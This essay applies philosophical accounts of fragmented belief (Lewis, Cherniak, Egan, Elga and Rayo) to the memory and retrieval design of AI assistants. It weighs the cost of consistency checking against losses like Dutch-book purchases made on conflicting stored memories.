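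*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. On Nassau Street, he points across the road when someone asks which way is north. On the train, he points along the tracks. Egan argues that a single set of beliefs that tolerates contradictions can't explain this, because the man doesn't act as if Princeton had an impossible layout. He follows one consistent map in one place and a different one in the other, rather than giving up or picking directions at random. Egan therefore compares the man's beliefs to an atlas, an image he borrows from the philosopher Seth Yalcin.

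Lewis meant his account to cover data banks and encyclopedias as well as people. He mentions the logician Nuel Belnap, who had considered how a question-answering computer could limit the effects of inconsistencies in its data. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a computer that reasons by formal proof could derive any answer from two conflicting entries. Language models don't answer questions by formal proof. An assistant with two addresses in its context might send a parcel to the wrong one, but it won't infer every other statement from the conflict. It therefore needs this protection less than Belnap's computer does.

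### Why a large memory needs compartments

Cherniak (1983) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that anyone with a large memory and limited time has to divide that memory. He relies on the standard psychological model of the time, in which working memory holds about six items and long-term memory has no practical limit. Beliefs in long-term memory are nearly inert, because a person can't reason from them or compare them until she recalls them.

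She also can't search her whole memory before the chance to act has passed, so she has to search part of it. Searching a random part would be useless, so her memory has to group together beliefs that are likely to matter together. These groups are the compartments, and beliefs in different compartments seldom come to mind at the same time.

Cherniak illustrates the risk of divided memory with Smith, who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. But he wants light, so he searches what he knows about sources of light and misses the danger, which is filed under ways of starting fires. Scientists make similar mistakes. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing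 there. They seem to have filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and they didn't consider that the mould might release something that stops bacteria.

Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality," though he sets limits on how memory should be divided. A search is spread too thinly if memory has no compartments. Too many small compartments break memory into unrelated pieces, and a few large, sealed ones start to resemble a split personality. A memory can also have a sensible number of compartments and still put the wrong beliefs together. Cherniak therefore shows that some division is necessary, but he doesn't justify any particular way of dividing memory or claim that human memory has found the best one.

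Cherniak also says that which beliefs belong together depends mostly on what the agent wants and is likely to ask. Inconsistent beliefs are an exception. They are always relevant to each other, because an agent has to maintain some consistency whatever its goals are. By this standard, similarity search does well with two conflicting addresses, which it groups because their wording is nearly the same, but badly with memories of a broken leg and a cycling habit. If the conjecture were true of all conflicts, he would have to consider that a flaw in the memory's design.

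His defence of compartments also assumes that people repair their beliefs when they consider the relevant ones together. Suppose Jones has proved at different stages of a long derivation that a = b and that b = c. He could understandably still wonder whether a = c. But if he seemed to have both results in mind and still couldn't see that a = c, we would doubt that he really had them in mind. Cherniak argues that this stricter reasoning in working memory has to make up for everything that goes unnoticed in long-term memory. Language models don't reliably reason this way about what is in their context. In the BEAM tests, models that had both contradictory statements in their context almost never reported the contradiction.

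### What it would cost to check everything

An alternative to compartments is to check the whole store for inconsistencies. With 1,000 memories there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare, and with 2,000 there are nearly two million. The work is easier to manage if the software compares each new memory with the existing ones when it is added.

But a check of every pair would miss the conflict among Lewis's three beliefs. Catching such conflicts means checking larger sets too, and 1,000 memories form about 41 billion sets of four.

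A truth table checks all the statements together by listing every combination of true and false. The statements are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. For n logically independent statements, the table has 2ⁿ lines. In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, an estimate of the age of the universe at the time. It still could not finish the table for 138 statements, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. It would check between 1 and 2 × 10⁴¹ of them, depending on the figure used for the width of a proton.

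Checking is usually easier than this calculation suggests, because a truth table is about the slowest method available. Logicians call the problem SAT, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the scheduling of conference sessions as one source of such problems. Programs for SAT rule out large parts of the table at once and often handle practical cases with far more than 138 statements, although no known method is fast in every case. For an assistant, the harder part is probably translating its memories into logic. "Broke a leg" doesn't formally contradict "cycles to work" until someone adds that people with broken legs don't cycle.

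A language model can avoid the translation by reading every memory. If each memory takes 25 tokens, a store of 1,000 takes 25,000, a small fraction of what the largest models accept. Cherniak's premise that the memory is too large to search therefore doesn't hold for many personal assistants. It is more plausible for a store that holds 100,000 memories or keeps whole conversations.

Even a consistent store would almost certainly contain errors. If each of 1,000 memories had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 23,000. Cherniak makes a related point about the preface paradox, in which someone makes her beliefs jointly inconsistent by adding the belief that at least some of them are false. Adding it would be absurd if she had only two other beliefs, but it is sensible given everything a person believes, because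 it is very likely true and she has better things to do than try to correct every false belief. Cherniak therefore thinks she should accept the inconsistency.

### Information that is available for only some purposes

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a divided memory by what information an agent can use in each situation. Their example is the reverse phone book, which lists the same people as an ordinary one but sorts them by number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized these books because knowing the name behind a number helped them win that person's trust. An ordinary phone book contained the same information, but searching it by number would have taken them hours.

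Similarly, the calendar would reveal the clash between the sofa delivery and the Lisbon flights by giving the assistant a different way to retrieve information it already has.

Elga and Rayo record such differences in what they call an access table. Each row pairs a situation with the information the agent can immediately use in it. One of their tables describes a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness might do the reverse, picking beardless men and describing a bearded one. The two have the same contradictory beliefs but would accuse different people, so noting that each believes both descriptions isn't enough.

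An assistant with retrieval has something very like an access table. The rows below are invented.

| Request | Memories in the context |
|---|---|
| Plan my commute for tomorrow | Cycles to work; office address |
| How long does a broken leg take to heal? | Broke a leg playing basketball |
| How do I get to work with my leg in a cast? | Cycles to work; broke a leg playing basketball |

As with the witnesses, a list of the stored memories wouldn't be enough to predict the replies. Two assistants with identical stores could give different advice because one retrieves three memories and the other twenty.

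The comparison is weaker for the fragments themselves. Lewis had two, and they were stable enough that he could go on using both for some time. Retrieval builds a new set for every request, and the sets overlap. A store of 1,000 memories contains about eight trillion possible sets of five, although geometry rules out some of them. If an assistant had Lewis's three beliefs and retrieved two at a time, it could retrieve either of his maps. It could also mix the fragments in the way Lewis avoided, by retrieving the two directions without the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, and conclude that they cross at right angles.

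The table is also much less useful if every wording of a request needs its own row. Elga and Rayo warn that an access table with very narrow situations merely lists what the agent would do and explains nothing. Egan has the same worry about fragmented models in general. A coarser table, with one row for commuting and one for health, would describe an assistant's usual behaviour but miss the cases in which a stray word brings both memories into the context. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) finds fragmentation models promising as an account of human reasoning, but even there he calls separately stored fragments a crude simplification.

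### When separation limits the damage

Egan also defends fragmentation on other grounds. People sometimes can't help forming beliefs in unreliable ways. A bad belief does less harm if it guides only part of what they do and they don't combine it freely with their other beliefs. A unified mind might adopt the bad belief everywhere, while a fragmented mind at least has another part that still follows the evidence.

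Tests of memory software give this argument some support. Deng and Sinchaisri found that wrongly retiring a fact could do more harm than leaving a conflict in the store.

But Egan's argument depends on the quarantined beliefs being the unreliable ones, while relevance-based retrieval separates memories by subject. If an assistant has wrongly recorded that a user can eat peanuts, retrieval will keep that memory out of conversations about her car, where it is harmless, and bring it into conversations about dinner, where it could hurt her. A filter based on where a memory came from would be closer to what Egan has in mind.

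Egan also observes that a good division of beliefs gives people the right ones for the task. Someone driving around Baltimore needs what he knows about Baltimore, not what he knows about New Brunswick. This is the strongest similarity between divided belief and ordinary retrieval. It is probably enough to justify retrieval for most requests, but not when retrieval leaves out a memory that would have changed the decision.

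### Two tickets that lose whatever happens

Betting makes the cost of a hidden inconsistency easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has evidence for a statement P in one compartment and evidence against it in another. In one context it has only the evidence for P and considers P 80% likely. It values a ticket that pays 1 if P is true at 0.80, so it buys one for 0.70. In another context it has only the evidence against P and considers P 20% likely, so it pays 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if P is false. The agent has now spent 1.40 on two tickets that together pay 1, so it loses 0.40 whether or not P is true.

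| | Ticket on P | Ticket against P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is true | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| P is false | −0.70 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

The agent has spent 1.40 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. It loses 0.40 whatever happens, although each purchase looked like a gain of 0.10 and the conflicting evidence never appeared in one context. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

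The loss occurs because the two probabilities add up to 1.60 instead of 1. If the agent had all its evidence in one context, it might think P anywhere from 20% to 80% likely, but it could never value both tickets at more than 0.70, and at 50% it would buy neither.

Elga and Rayo propose that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value according to the beliefs available in its current situation. They develop this approach further in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), where they represent a single state of mind as a family of probability assignments, each for a different choice. By the simple version of this rule, both purchases are rational. That seems fair as a judgement of each choice, since the agent did the best it could with the beliefs available to it, but the agent still loses the 0.40.

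An assistant's purchases can work like betting tickets. Suppose one memory implies that a user will be at home in August because her sister is coming to stay, and another implies that she'll be away because she has agreed to a month's work in Leeds. In a conversation about food, the assistant orders a non-refundable meal kit for $70, which is worth $100 to her if she is at home. In a conversation about her cat, it books a non-refundable sitter for $70, which is worth $100 to her if she is away. Either way, she pays $140 for $100 of value and is $40 worse off. Conflicting promises cause problems for the same reason, since each can look sensible in the conversation where the assistant makes it.

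Two conversations with a stateless model may not belong to one agent. Egan raises a similar question about people, asking how much fragmentation a single thinking subject can survive, and leaves it open. Either way, the user pays for both the meal kit and the cat sitter.

### When a hidden conflict is cheaper than a check

A defender of divided memory can accept all this and reply that such pairs of purchases are rare, while checking is expensive. Cherniak's argument points the same way, since he treats occasional mistakes as a fair price for a memory that works. Whether the reply succeeds depends on the numbers. Let n be the number of such losses a year, L the average loss, d the share of them that a check would prevent, and c the yearly cost of checking. Leaving the conflicts alone is cheaper only if

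n · d · L < c

Suppose a user suffers a $40 loss of this kind every two years, and checking would prevent half of these losses, saving her $10 a year on average. Comparing all 499,500 pairs once a year, at a hundredth of a cent each, would cost about $50, so the reply would be right. But if a model instead read the whole store once a month, at 10 cents a time, checking would cost $1.20 a year and the reply would be wrong.

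The result also depends on whether the model notices the conflicts it reads. If reading the whole store prevented only 3% of the losses, it would save 60 cents a year, less than the $1.20 it would cost. The BEAM scores were about that low, but those models were answering ordinary questions. A model told to look for conflicts would probably find more, and the newest models would do better still.

The reply works only if the losses are small as well as rare. An allergy might matter only once in ten years and still justify a lot of checking. The losses must also be accidental. Someone who knew which wording retrieved which memory could repeatedly sell the agent both tickets, making a profit of 0.40 each time.

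The reply is weakest against the proposal that the assistant run extra checks only when a decision matters. Before paying for a meal kit that it can't return, the assistant could search again for the user's plans in August, and would probably find the agreement about Leeds. This takes one extra search, and the assistant doesn't have to check the rest of its memory store. Cherniak points out that agents have to choose which inquiries are worth making, and that they can't investigate every such choice without starting an endless regress. A simple rule, such as searching again before any irreversible purchase, avoids the regress. But the assistant still has to guess what kind of memory might show that it is wrong, which is easier for a conflict of dates than for a hazard like a bark scorpion in a boot.

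### Whether people need both beliefs in mind

Cherniak discusses work from 1960 in which the psychologist W. J. McGuire looked for what he called the Socratic effect. On this hypothesis, people's beliefs about logically related statements become more consistent when someone asks them to state those beliefs, even without arguing or giving them new information. McGuire also proposed that stating inconsistent opinions close together in time makes the barriers between compartments more permeable.

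Cherniak takes the effect as an example of the stricter standard that applies in working memory. He also argues that any creature with a memory like ours would need something like it. Beliefs in long-term memory barely interact, so the creature could stay consistent enough to have beliefs at all only by correcting some of them when they came to mind.

The Socratic effect suggests that having two beliefs active together helps people reconcile them, but it can't show that this is always necessary. Cherniak describes a rival school of memory research, the constructive approach, in which new information can merge with older knowledge between learning and recall. Even in that school, some researchers thought the merging happened in a working memory of limited capacity. An assistant that summarises its memories in the background does something fairly similar, although the model still has to read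 the memories in one context to combine them.

An agent that brings conflicting beliefs together and drops one may also keep other beliefs that depended on it. Egan cites experiments from the 1980s in which people kept beliefs after receiving evidence that should have eliminated them. He adds that someone who gives up a discredited belief may keep the conclusions she drew from it. An assistant that corrects a user's home address could likewise keep a note recommending a gym near the old one.

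When Lewis put his two maps together, his beliefs changed, and he didn't need to repeat the exercise the next time he took the train. An assistant, by contrast, can work out from two retrieved addresses that a user has moved and give her a good answer, while both addresses stay in the store unchanged. Unless the software saves the conclusion and retires the old address, the next request starts from the same contradiction. In a store-all memory, saving the conclusion only adds a third memory, which has to be retrieved along with the other two.
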